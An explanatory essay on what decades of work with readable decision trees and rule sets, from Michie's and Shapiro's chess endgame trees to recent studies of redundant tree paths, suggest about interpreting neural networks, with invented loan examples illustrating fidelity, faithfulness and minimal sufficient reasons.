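# What readable decision trees and rule sets teach about interpreting neural networks

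## Trees, rules, neural networks and what it means to understand a model

In machine learning, a computer program builds a model from examples, such as past loan applications and their outcomes. The model then turns a new input into an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Decision trees and rule sets are models made of statements that a person can read, and researchers in the 1980s and 1990s built them partly for that reason. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language and image systems, consists of large tables of numbers, and nobody can tell what it does by reading through them. Interpretability research tries to find out how such a network arrives at its outputs, often by looking for readable parts inside it. Researchers who worked with trees and rules had readable parts from the start, and they have decades of experience with how much such parts help a person understand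 a model.

### Trees and rules

A decision tree is a model that asks a sequence of questions about an input and gives its answer at the end of the path that the input follows. This invented tree handles loan applications:

```
Income above 30,000?
    yes: Missed a debt payment in the past year?
             yes: refuse
             no:  approve
    no:  Does someone guarantee the loan?
             yes: approve
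             no:  refuse
```

An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed no payment goes down the "yes" branch, then the "no" branch, and gets the loan. The three questions are the tree's internal nodes and the four answers are its leaves. Each path from top to bottom is also an if-then rule, so the same model fits on four lines:

- If income is above 30,000 and the applicant missed no payment, approve.
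- If income is above 30,000 and the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
- If income is 30,000 or less and someone guarantees the loan, approve.
- If income is 30,000 or less and nobody guarantees the loan, refuse.

These lines form a rule set, because each rule applies on its own, in any order. A rule list is shorter, but a person has to try its rules in order until one applies: if income is above 30,000 and the applicant missed a payment, refuse; otherwise, if income is above 30,000, approve; otherwise, if someone guarantees the loan, approve; otherwise, refuse. Read alone, the third rule would approve an applicant who earns 40,000, has a guarantor and missed a payment, but the list refuses that applicant under its first rule.

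People can write such a tree by hand, but machine learning programs calculate theirs from examples. C4.5 was one of the two most widely used tree-building programs when *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) described it. At each node, the basic form of C4.5 picks the question that gains the most information about the right answer. The information still missing at a node is the sum of −p log₂ p over the classes, where p is the share of the node's examples in each class. For example, if borrowers repaid 8 of 16 past loans, the missing information is 1 bit. Suppose the income question splits the loans into two groups of 8, with 6 repaid loans in one group and 2 in the other. Each group still lacks 0.81 bits, so the question gains 0.19 bits. C4.5 compares this gain with that of every other available question, picks the best, and repeats the procedure within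 each group. The calculation does not take into account whether a banker would ask that question, or ask it at that point.

### Why early researchers wanted readable models

Much of the early interest in readable rules came from expert systems, programs that give advice in a specialist's field. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined them as sources of advice and explanation. He thought the main difficulty was getting knowledge from human experts in a usable form, and proposed having a computer derive rules from decisions that experts had made. These rules were meant to be used alongside rules written by experts, so it mattered that they looked similar. *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (Michalski, 1983) made this a principle, the comprehensibility postulate. As Craven quotes it, the results of computer induction should be "semantically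 and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce", and their components should make sense as single chunks that a person can put into natural language. Craven adds the practical reasons that doctors want to know how a diagnostic program reaches its conclusions before they trust it, and that a scientist can learn something from a model only by reading what the program found.

B. P. Bloomfield had doubts about using computer induction to build such systems. Bratko and Michie replied to him in *Some comments on rule induction*, and as they read him, he thought hand-written rules were somehow more dependable.

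The postulate concerns a model's form, which is easy to check. Michie also set a standard for whether people learn anything from the model. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, recounts his three criteria from 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people who study its result then do better than people who study only the data. Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion, and rule learners meet the strong one. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier documented attempt to show that any system met the ultra-strong criterion. So for about three decades, researchers largely accepted a readable form in place of evidence that readers understood the model.

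### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds the results to a fixed number called the bias, and passes on a value that depends on the total. Craven works through a network with one such unit and five yes-or-no inputs, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. The unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If inputs one and two are "yes" and input five is "no", the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, whatever the remaining inputs are, so the output is 1. Two more rules cover the other cases where the output is 1: inputs one, two and three are all "yes", or inputs one and three are "yes" and input five is "no". Together, the three rules match the unit's output for all 32 combinations of inputs.

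Larger networks have additional layers of units, called hidden layers, between input and output. Training gradually adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the network's error on the examples. Craven explains why a trained network is hard to interpret. Even the networks of 1996 typically had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, so nobody can state it in isolation. The hidden units are also hard to interpret, because a concept people would recognize usually appears as a pattern across many units, and each unit contributes to many concepts.

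Nothing in training favours one unit per concept, because the next layer adds up weighted values and can use a concept spread over several units as easily as one confined to a single unit. Suppose two hidden units, A and B, carry two facts about a loan applicant. Owning a home adds 1 to both A and B. Being a student adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B. A home-owner who is not a student then produces A = 1 and B = 1, and a student who owns no home produces A = 1 and B = −1. Unit A has the same value for both people, so it stands for neither fact. But A + B is 2 for every home-owner and 0 for everyone else, and A − B is 2 for every student and 0 for everyone else.

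Each of these sums is a direction in the space of the units' values. Researchers now use the word "feature" for a direction or a single unit inside a network that they take to stand for one concept. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which directions to look for. One current method of finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's internal activity using a few active features out of many.

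A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. For example, a researcher might claim that the home-ownership input, units A and B, and their connections to the output account for all the extra approvals that home-owners get. The usual test of such a claim is an intervention, in which the researcher changes an internal part of the model and observes the effect on the output. To remove home ownership from a home-owner's application, the researcher subtracts 1 from A and 1 from B midway through the calculation and lets the rest run. If the answer does not change, the units carried the information but this answer did not depend on it. To test a whole circuit, the researcher can disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives, then disable the circuit instead and see whether the behaviour stops.

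### Understanding the whole and understanding the parts

By the time neural networks had overtaken trees on many tasks, people commonly said that trees and simple linear models were interpretable and that networks were not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that few of the papers making such claims defined the word. He distinguished several meanings, two of which matter most for comparing a tree with a network. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and carry out every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. For example, a node in a medical tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

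A model can be decomposable without being simulatable as a whole. A tree in which every path has ten yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant is asked only ten of them. With twenty questions on every path, the tree contains more than a million, and an applicant is still asked only twenty. Lipton points out that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of the path from top to bottom, so simulatability divides into two kinds, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work of a single prediction. The million-question tree is decomposable because every question is in plain words. A clerk could work out any single answer in a few minutes, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind or say in general which applicants it refuses.

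Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not "intrinsically interpretable", since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, Craven's unit with its five weights is far easier to work through than the million-question tree. Interpretability therefore depends on the particular model and the particular reader, rather than on the type of model. Trees and networks still differ in practice, because the networks that people most want to understand are far from compact.

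Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, which rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. A more awkward weakness is that a part may have a clear meaning that changes with the rest of the model. In a linear model, a weight seems to show how strongly one factor is associated with the outcome. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight alone can say what it means and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

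### A loan network and a wrong explanation

Simulatability and decomposability describe a model that someone inspects directly. Very often people get something else, a short explanation of a model too large to inspect, and then the question is how good the explanation is. Suppose that a bank's neural network approves loans by postcode alone. Applicants from certain postcodes get a loan and all others do not. An analyst who does not know this studies 100 applications and proposes the explanation that the network approves people with an income above 30,000. Richer people tend to live in the approved postcodes, so the applicants divide like this:

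| | Income above 30,000 | Income 30,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Approved postcode: network approves | 55 | 5 |
| Other postcode: network refuses | 3 | 37 |

The income rule gives the same answer as the network for 55 + 37 = 92 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 92%. Craven and Shavlik (1995) used "fidelity" in this sense in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, for decision trees they built to imitate neural networks.

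The rule is also highly comprehensible. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people apply a model to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. They record study time separately. Almost anybody can apply "income above 30,000" without error. But the measure covers only how well people apply the rule, and someone who applies it perfectly will still mispredict the network's output for 8 applicants in 100.

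Plausibility is how readily a person accepts an explanation as convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, and they stress that this judgement is subjective. They distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility with the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this model, but it doesn't fit anything people know about the weather. The income rule is comprehensible, and it is also plausible because lenders care about income and a loan officer would readily accept it.

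The explanation is still unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation the model performs, and this network does not use income in its computation. Lipton describes the same gap in a system where one model chose actions in a game and a second model learned to produce the kind of explanations that human players had given. He warns that such explanations may fail to describe the first model's decisions, "however plausible they appear". He sees the same pattern in admissions officers, whose appeals to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise discrimination.

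One kind of evidence that can show the income rule is a false explanation of the network is the 8 applicants on whom the two disagree. Of these, 5 had low incomes and approved postcodes and got a loan, and 3 had high incomes and other postcodes and did not. An analyst who looked at the 8 together might notice the postcodes, but one who saw only the 92% fidelity score might dismiss them as noise. The score also depends on who applies. In a town where half the people in every postcode earn more than 30,000, the same rule would agree with the same network only half the time. If the applicants with high incomes were exactly those living in approved postcodes, fidelity would be 100% and the explanation would still be false.

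The other kind of evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. For example, the network approves an applicant with an income of 45,000 and an approved postcode. If we change only the postcode to one outside the approved area, the network refuses, although the income rule still predicts approval. If we restore the postcode and cut the income to 15,000, the network approves. Across all 100 applications, moving the applicant into or out of the approved area always reverses the answer, and changing the income never does. This is the reasoning behind an intervention, applied to the input instead of an internal part. It works even when the income and postcode rules agree on every application in the original data.

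The three rules for Craven's unit agree with it on all 32 possible inputs. This is a stronger result than perfect agreement on a sample, because no input remains on which they could differ. The unit itself still works by adding up weights, not by checking rules. Whether the rules count as faithful therefore depends on the question. They correctly describe which inputs produce which output, but not the arithmetic in between. For a small unit the difference hardly matters, but a researcher who wants to alter a network, or predict what further training will do to it, needs to know about the arithmetic.

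### Three claims

The history of trees and rule sets bears on three claims about understanding a model, and each also applies to neural networks if the comparison is sound.

One claim is that a person may be able to state what every part of a model means and still not understand the model, where understanding means being able to use it or predict what it will do. The claim would be wrong if people who could read each rule could regularly apply the whole model and predict its behavior.

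Another claim is that size proxies are a poor substitute for tests with people. A size proxy is a count of something, such as nodes, rules, active features or the connections in a circuit, and researchers often treat a low count as a sign that people will understand. One limit is clear without any experiment. Bibal and Frénay (2016) observe in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* that nobody can usefully compare the number of nodes in a decision tree with the number in a neural network. Within one type of model, only user studies can show whether people make fewer errors and take less time when there are fewer parts.

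The last claim is that expert approval does not show an explanation to be right. Some practitioners of the 1980s kept only those machine-made rules that a specialist in the field found intelligible and plausible. The loan officer example is invented, so it shows only that an expert could approve an unsound rule. Evidence on how often real experts do so, and how often they reject sound rules because the reasoning looks strange, has to come from fields such as medicine, where specialists have judged machine-made rules and someone could check the outcome.

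## Chess endgame trees that were correct but hard for players to use

When a doctor cannot follow a decision tree, it can take years to find out whether the tree is wrong or just obscure. This is easier to settle for chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain on the board. A computer can work backwards from finished positions and record the correct result for every legal position, so anyone can check a tree against the complete list. By the early 1980s, Donald Michie and the researchers around him had trees that passed this check without error, but they had come to doubt that chess players could make much use of them.

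### How ID3 builds a tree

These trees came from ID3, a program that Ross Quinlan had designed by 1979 and later developed into C4.5. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes it in detail. Shapiro's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), introduces it with a small problem about when to use an umbrella. ID3 receives three facts, which Quinlan calls attributes: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether the person is sheltered, and whether the person is already soaked. An umbrella makes sense in only one of the twelve combinations, when it is wet and the person is neither sheltered nor soaked.

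Like C4.5, ID3 chooses its questions by information gain. Asking about the weather gains 0.14 bits, because only the wet cases then leave any doubt about the answer. Asking about shelter gains 0.09 bits, as does asking whether the person is soaked. ID3 therefore puts the weather first and repeats the calculation for the wet cases, where the two remaining questions tie and the program uses the one the user listed first.

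A chess dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of positions, so ID3 starts with a small random sample. It builds a tree from the sample, runs the tree on the remaining positions, adds some of the ones the tree got wrong to the sample, and builds again. It stops when no errors remain. If the dataset covers every legal position, the finished tree classifies all of them correctly.

ID3 depends on the attributes a person supplies. If two positions have the same value for every attribute but different verdicts, no tree using those attributes can separate them. Shapiro calls this a clash. ID3 can report a clash but cannot create the attribute needed to resolve it.

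### A rook against a knight

Quinlan's test case was the endgame of king and rook against king and knight, where the tree had to tell whether the knight's side was safe or lost. In 1979 he set seven problems of this kind, in order of difficulty. The third had 647 cases and seven attributes. Four were distances between pieces, such as Black's king and the knight, each with three possible values, and the other three were yes-or-no facts. *Learning Efficient Classification Procedures and Their Application to Chess End Games* (Quinlan, 1983) later gave correct and very fast rules for positions lost in two or three ply, where a ply is one move by one player.

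The trees were economical too. Michie (1982) compared three ways of making one difficult chess classification, with memory counted in thousands of computer words:

| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory | Time × memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ahead through the possible moves | 7.67 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Look up the position in a stored table | 1.12 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Decision tree built by ID3 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

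Quinlan's best handwritten program for the task was about 30% less efficient than the tree. On a harder problem the gap grew to 400%. Michie remarked that chess masters easily recognize the patterns in such positions, but that writing those patterns into a program was practically impossible.

None of these figures measures how well people could follow the trees. Members of Michie's circle judged that people could not, and they seem to have based this on reading the trees themselves. Shapiro, reviewing the earlier work, describes the rules produced by computer induction as machine-oriented and opaque to the user. He reports no trial in which players studied one of Quinlan's trees and then used it to classify new positions.

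### The human window

Players did complain about a different kind of program, one that took its moves from a stored table. Michie (1985) recounts that when the chess players Berliner and Day faced such a program, they wanted to ask about its strategy, but neither the program nor its author could offer any explanation beyond the fact that the move was in the table. The table covered the whole endgame but contained nothing about goals, risks or tactical ideas. Michie wanted what he called a conceptual interface, through which a program could tell a player, for instance, that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board.

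A stored table requires far more memory than a person has, and a search through possible moves requires far more calculation than a person can do. Michie called the range between these extremes the human window. In the endgame of king and pawn against king, for example, a player often needs to know whether the pawn can run to the last rank and become a queen without help from its own king. A simple search may have to examine up to 30,000 positions to settle this for one starting position, and a table would have to store an answer for each of the 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. Shapiro's decision tree has 17 nodes. When he left out two attributes that deal with rare special cases, the tree shrank to 13 nodes and was still right on all but one or two positions (99.998%). He suggested that people might be better off with the shorter rule, provided they had some other way of handling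 the exceptions.

Even a rule set of moderate size can be hard to understand. In 1977 D. Beal wrote a set of 48 rules that decides whether a king-and-pawn position is won or drawn. The rules are correct, fast and compact, and a patient person could apply them, but Shapiro reports that they were completely opaque to anyone who inspected them. Presumably a player could carry out each test without recognizing any chess idea in it.

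Kopec and Michie described this mismatch between machine representations and human concepts in a 1983 report and warned that it could be dangerous outside chess. Shapiro retells an example that Kopec had used the year before. In 1975 productivity at the Hoogovens steelworks' hot strip mill fell abruptly after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the theory behind the control programs. They waited until something was plainly going wrong and intervened too late, and output dropped below that of plants with traditional controls. The inquiry recommended displays that would help operators predict the process and understand the automation's decisions. The control programs were not learned trees, so the case is evidence about the harm of not understanding a machine of any kind.

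### Splitting the problem into named parts

In 1982, Shapiro and his colleague T. Niblett proposed a remedy called structured induction. An expert divides the problem into sub-problems that have names in the expert's vocabulary, and divides again any that are still too hard. A programmer writes code for the simplest questions. ID3 then learns a small tree for each sub-problem, from the bottom up, and each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it.

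They tried this first on king and pawn against king, with Niblett as the expert. He split it into five sub-problems, based largely on a chess textbook:

- whether the pawn can run
- how to treat a pawn at the edge of the board
- whether White's king can reach a certain winning arrangement in front of the pawn
- what happens with the pawn on the fifth or sixth rank
- what happens with the pawn on the seventh rank

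The trees for the subproblems had between 7 and about 20 nodes. ID3 needed 60 examples in total, compared with 304 for the undivided problem.

The five trees together did not fully solve the endgame. In one position that Shapiro shows, Black can stop the pawn from running by moving the king to one of three squares, or stop White from reaching the winning arrangement by moving it to a fourth. The sub-trees for these two plans correctly classify each as one White cannot force. But Black has only one move, and no single move stops both plans, so White wins. A reader who understood all five sub-trees would still have judged this position a draw, so Shapiro had to add a sixth question about interference between the plans.

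The harder test was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn on the a7 square, one step from promotion. It has 209,718 legal positions. Shapiro found no treatment of it in the chess books he consulted, and the masters he asked did not believe that anyone could write the rule down from introspection. The division into sub-problems started from a simple thought. A pawn so close to promotion should win unless Black can delay it and profit from the delay. This is the top tree, with the number of positions that each answer settles:

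```
Can White capture the rook safely?
    yes: won (21,391)
    no:  Can Black profit from a simple delay to the pawn?
             yes: not won (43,663)
             no:  Does a black piece control the promotion square?
                      yes: not won (36,081)
                      no:  Is White in stalemate?
                               yes: not won (48)
                               no:  Is there a delayed skewer?
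```

yes: not won (101)

no:  won (108,434)
```

In a skewer, the rook checks the king along a line, the king has to step aside, and the rook captures the new queen behind it. In a delayed skewer, Black first gives another check to force the king onto that line. Each of these questions is a phrase that a player might use, but some take many steps to answer. The question about a simple delay is itself a tree of five questions about whether Black gains time from a threat of checkmate, the white king's standing on the promotion square, a check, a double attack, or a hidden check. Four of those five have trees of their own. The complete solution has nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all.

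Shapiro kept every tree to at most seven questions and tried to fit the code for each basic question on one screen. When the code for one question reached 55 lines, he turned it into a sub-problem with five questions of its own. The trees also have an unusually simple shape, in which one answer to nearly every question gives the result and the other leads to the next question, so a reader never has to keep several branches in mind.

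### Testing the rule against an expert

Shapiro and two graduate students, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, built the first version in four weeks. None of them was a strong player, and their rule was wrong on 1,918 positions. The team then turned to Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, who supplied 263 examples meant to break the rule and exposed 23 faults. After another six weeks, the rule was wrong on 15 of 209,718 positions.

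The team had done all this without a complete list of verdicts. When the list became available, Shapiro found and corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours, whereas errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about twenty times as long. He credits self-commenting, in which the program prints each question and its answer as it classifies a position, so that an expert can see which step went wrong. This is the closest the thesis comes to showing that the readable form helped someone. But the list also showed him exactly which positions to look at, so the speedup may not be due to self-commenting alone.

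Kopec saw three versions of such an explanation for one position. The first listed the questions in the order the program asked them, the second restated them as reasons followed by conclusions, and the third kept only the reasons that mattered to the verdict. He preferred the third, which was the shortest. This is one player's opinion of one example, and nobody checked whether he could predict the rule's verdicts better from that version.

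Shapiro reports that he knew nothing about this endgame at first, but by the later stages he could discuss its complexities with Kopec as an equal. This resembles what Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires, which is that studying a program's result improves people's performance. But Shapiro had spent weeks building and debugging the rule, and someone who only received the finished trees might have learned much less.

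### Did the named concepts make the difference?

To see what the division into sub-problems added, Shapiro also ran ID3 on the rook endgame without it. He supplied 36 of the basic questions he had developed for the structured version, and ID3 arranged them in one large tree. He produced 50 such trees, all of them correct. They averaged 95.6 nodes, against 108 for the structured solution, and took about 15% less computation to run. Shapiro still considered them much less understandable. If he was right, choosing the model with fewer nodes would have meant choosing the one that was harder to understand, which is one reason why later researchers tested on people whether a model's size is a good proxy for how understandable it is.

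Shapiro also tried to measure the expert's contribution. White wins 62% of the positions, and knowing only this leaves 0.959 bits of uncertainty about the verdict on each one. Shapiro took the 61 examples that had been enough to learn the structured trees, removed the division into sub-problems, and had ID3 build 66 ordinary trees from them. On average, these trees were right on only 72% of positions and supplied 0.151 bits. A correct rule supplies all 0.959 bits, so he attributed the difference of 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the expert's structure. He conceded that some of the loss may be due to ID3, which has to handle every attribute at once when there are no sub-problems. The 84% measures how much human structure helps a learning program that has few examples, not how much it helps people who read the result.

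Shapiro's only evidence on whether people could use the trees is his own ratings, and he had invented the method he was rating. He rated the unstructured trees "poor" for brain-compatibility, meaning that a person can understand a rule and check it mentally on any given case. He rated the structured pawn trees "good" and the structured rook trees "excellent". He did not test the remaining combination, in which an expert supplies the examples but no structure, but said that somebody should.

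The evidence is consistent with the idea that named concepts, supplied by people, made the trees usable, but other things changed too. Each structured tree was shorter and had the simple one-branch shape, and in the rook endgame an expert had chosen the examples. The missing experiment would give the nine trees to some players and a single large tree to others of similar strength, then measure their errors and time on new positions. A third group could use the nine trees with meaningless labels instead of names. Later researchers ran experiments on intermediate concepts with other material, and recently four chess grandmasters studied concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a neural network that plays chess.

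Shapiro's comparison of his two endgames suggests that naming a question does not by itself make it understandable. He found the pawn trees less understandable than the rook trees, even though both had named parts and the same simple shape. In the pawn endgame, the team had a complete list of verdicts from the start, so when a question failed on a position, they often changed its code to fix that one failure. The questions kept their names, but their definitions became cumbersome and opaque. In the rook endgame, Kopec and the others had to be able to criticize each question, which kept its definition close to what they meant by it.

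A readable tree can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The experts proposed several questions for the top of the rook tree, including whether White is already in checkmate. ID3 left that question out because the others together already gave the correct verdict on every checkmate. In one such position, White's king stands on the promotion square, and the rule answers "not won" because the king is in the pawn's way. The verdict is correct, and the printed explanation accurately reports the program's steps, but a player who asked why White was not winning would read that the pawn was delayed, not that White had already been checkmated. The experts did not mind at first, since they rarely look for checkmate in this endgame. Shapiro concluded that a rule must reach its answers for the right reasons if it is to explain them, and he proposed letting the expert impose conditions on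 ID3, such as requiring the checkmate question to appear in the tree.

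## What a single path or a single rule leaves out

Shapiro's rook tree gave a misleading explanation for a king already in checkmate, and one more question would have fixed it. But a path can mislead a reader even when every question is well chosen and every answer is correct. For some very simple functions, no tree can avoid such paths.

### A tree that repeats itself

Suppose a bank approves a loan if at least one of the applicant's guarantors has both a job and a clean credit record. Let x1 stand for "guarantor 1 has a job", y1 for "guarantor 1 has a clean record", and so on. With n guarantors, the bank approves when "(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or ... or (xn and yn)" is true. As a rule set, this takes n rules of two conditions each, and a default that refuses everybody else. This is a tree for two guarantors:

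```
Does guarantor 1 have a job?
    yes: Does guarantor 1 have a clean record?
             yes: approve
             no:  Does guarantor 2 have a job?
                      yes: Does guarantor 2 have a clean record?
                               yes: approve
                               no:  refuse
                      no:  refuse
    no:  Does guarantor 2 have a job?
             yes: Does guarantor 2 have a clean record?
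                      yes: approve
                      no:  refuse
             no:  refuse
```

The questions about guarantor 2 appear twice, because guarantor 1 can fail in two ways and the branches of a tree never rejoin. Let T(n) be the number of questions for n guarantors. The tree needs two questions about the first guarantor and two copies of the tree for the others, so T(n) = 2 + 2T(n−1), with T(0) = 0. Adding 2 to both sides gives T(n) + 2 = 2(T(n−1) + 2). So T(n) + 2 starts at 2 and doubles with each guarantor, which gives T(n) = 2^(n+1) − 2. For ten guarantors, the tree has 2,046 questions and the rule set has ten rules. The tree also shows the difference between Lipton's two senses of size, since no applicant faces more than 20 of the 2,046 questions.

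Asking the questions in a better order would not help much. A path that correctly refuses an applicant must include a failed check for every guarantor. Suppose each guarantor fails on exactly one point, either the job or the record. With ten guarantors, there are 2^10 = 1,024 such applicants. Any two of them differ on which point some guarantor fails, so a path that includes the failed check for one applicant's guarantor would not fit the other applicant, whose guarantor passes that check. Each of these applicants therefore needs a separate path, and any error-free tree for this function has at least 1,024 leaves where the applicant is refused.

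### What the answer depended on

Suppose an applicant's first nine guarantors have jobs but bad records, and the tenth has a job and a clean record. The applicant's path has 20 conditions, two for each guarantor. Only the last two matter, because anyone whose tenth guarantor has a job and a clean record gets the loan. A reader who took the whole path as the explanation might even think the nine bad records helped the applicant.

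Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) used this function in *On Explaining Decision Trees* to show that the gap can grow without limit, because the path gets longer with each added pair while two conditions still suffice. When they gave a standard tree-learning program every possible input for two pairs, it produced the six-question tree above. Removing any question from that tree would make some of its answers wrong.

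They compare each path with what we can call a minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of facts about an input that meets two requirements. Every input that shares those facts gets the same answer, and if we drop any one of the facts, some input that shares the rest gets a different answer. "Minimal" means that nothing in the set can go. It does not mean that no shorter reason exists. These are the seven paths of the two-guarantor tree, with the part of each that suffices:

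| Path | Answer | Minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 has job, 1 has clean record | approve | the whole path |
| 1 has job, 1 has bad record, 2 has job, 2 has clean record | approve | 2 has job, 2 has clean record |
| 1 has job, 1 has bad record, 2 has job, 2 has bad record | refuse | 1 has bad record, 2 has bad record |
| 1 has job, 1 has bad record, 2 has no job | refuse | 1 has bad record, 2 has no job |
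| 1 has no job, 2 has job, 2 has clean record | approve | 2 has job, 2 has clean record |
| 1 has no job, 2 has job, 2 has bad record | refuse | 1 has no job, 2 has bad record |
| 1 has no job, 2 has no job | refuse | the whole path |

Five of the seven paths contain a condition that the answer did not depend on, but a reader can't tell this from the path alone. To find the reason for the second path, for instance, a program has to look at the four paths that end in refusal. Each of them must conflict with some condition that the reason keeps, or an applicant could satisfy the reason and still be refused. One refusal path conflicts with the second path only over guarantor 2's job, and another only over guarantor 2's record, so the reason must keep both conditions. Those two conditions also rule out the other two refusal paths, so the reason can omit every condition about guarantor 1.

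A path can also contain too little. If both guarantors have jobs and clean records, the tree approves the loan after two questions about guarantor 1. Those two answers are a minimal sufficient reason, but guarantor 2's job and clean record are another, and the path doesn't show it. The applicant would therefore still get the loan if guarantor 1 lost their job, though a reader who saw only the path might expect otherwise.

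This case also shows a limit of changing one fact at a time. No single change reverses the approval, so each of the four facts looks irrelevant when we test it alone. The answer changes only if both guarantors fail, which means changing at least one fact about each. The same problem arises in neural networks whose circuits contain redundant parts.

### How often paths contain conditions they do not need

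The statistician Leo Breiman, as Izza and colleagues quote him, gave trees an "A+" for interpretability. Part of the appeal is that a path looks like a short explanation. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved that a path can be longer than necessary even in the smallest possible tree. Suppose the bank asks only whether at least one of m guarantors has a job. Whichever guarantor the tree starts with, a "yes" decides the answer and a "no" leaves the same problem with one guarantor fewer. Every error-free tree for this function therefore has a path with m − 1 "no" answers followed by a "yes", although the final "yes" alone is enough to explain the result. This is true even of the smallest tree, which needs all m of its questions.

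Paths can contain redundant conditions because sufficient reasons can overlap, while each case follows exactly one path. "Guarantor 1 has a job" and "guarantor 2 has a job" are each sufficient, and both may be true of the same applicant, so one of the two paths needs an extra condition to separate it from the other. A tree avoids redundant conditions only if its paths are minimal sufficient reasons, which requires a set of reasons that covers every case without overlapping. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow this and that such trees should be very rare in practice.

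Their measurements mostly agree. In the 2020 paper, they ran two tree-learning programs on 80 public datasets. They limited the first, a recent tool from the company Interpretable AI, to six questions per path and let the second, an older program called ITI, build deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant condition. Of the 30 Interpretable AI trees they list individually, three had no redundant paths, while 86% of paths were redundant in the tree for a dataset of car ratings. They also report that redundant paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs in some ITI trees. That figure counts every combination of values equally, including combinations that may never occur, so it does not give the share of real cases affected.

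The 2022 paper adds 24 trees that others had published in textbooks, surveys and similar works. All 24 have redundant paths, which make up 11% to 80% of each tree's paths. The problem is less serious than these figures suggest, because eight of the trees have only two questions and three answers. A tree that small, with two different attributes and two possible outcomes, must have one redundant path, and a reader can easily spot it.

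More surprisingly, a tree can be as small as possible and still have paths with unnecessary conditions. The programs OSDT and GOSDT search for the best balance between accuracy and a small number of leaves, yet between 55% and 75% of the paths in their trees had unnecessary conditions. One of these trees, for positions in tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions: X is not in the centre, the top left or the bottom left, and X is in the bottom right and the top right. The last two conditions are enough to determine the tree's answer.

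The gap between a path and the conditions that fix its answer matters more as paths get longer. In a tree for thyroid data, one path had a length of 40, though five or six attributes were enough to fix its answer. (A long path may test the same attribute several times.) A published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease has paths with 19 tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev checked one of these paths by hand and found that at least ten of its tests were unnecessary. A doctor who reads that path as an explanation of the diagnosis has to consider at least ten findings that weren't needed to reach it.

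### The hidden conditions of a rule list

Rules in a list have a different problem, as the earlier loan list showed: the text of a rule leaves out a condition that it needs, the failure of every rule before it. Here is another invented list for loans:

1. If the applicant missed a payment and has no job, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a guarantor and owns a home, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
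4. Otherwise, if the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant has a job, a guarantor and a home, and has missed no payment. Rule 2 approves the loan. But "has a guarantor and owns a home" is not a sufficient reason, because rule 1 would refuse someone with both who had missed a payment and lost their job. One way to prevent this is to add "missed no payment", which makes owning a home unnecessary. If the applicant had no home, rule 2 would not apply, rule 3 would not apply because no payment was missed, and rule 4 would approve the loan. So "missed no payment and has a guarantor" is a minimal sufficient reason. The only other one is "has a job, a guarantor and a home". Neither is the text of rule 2, and we had to read the rules before and after it to find them.

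The hidden part grows quickly. A rule with two conditions can fail in two ways, so nine such rules can fail in 2^9 = 512 combinations of ways. The tenth rule applies only when all nine have failed, so writing it to be correct on its own would require up to 512 versions.

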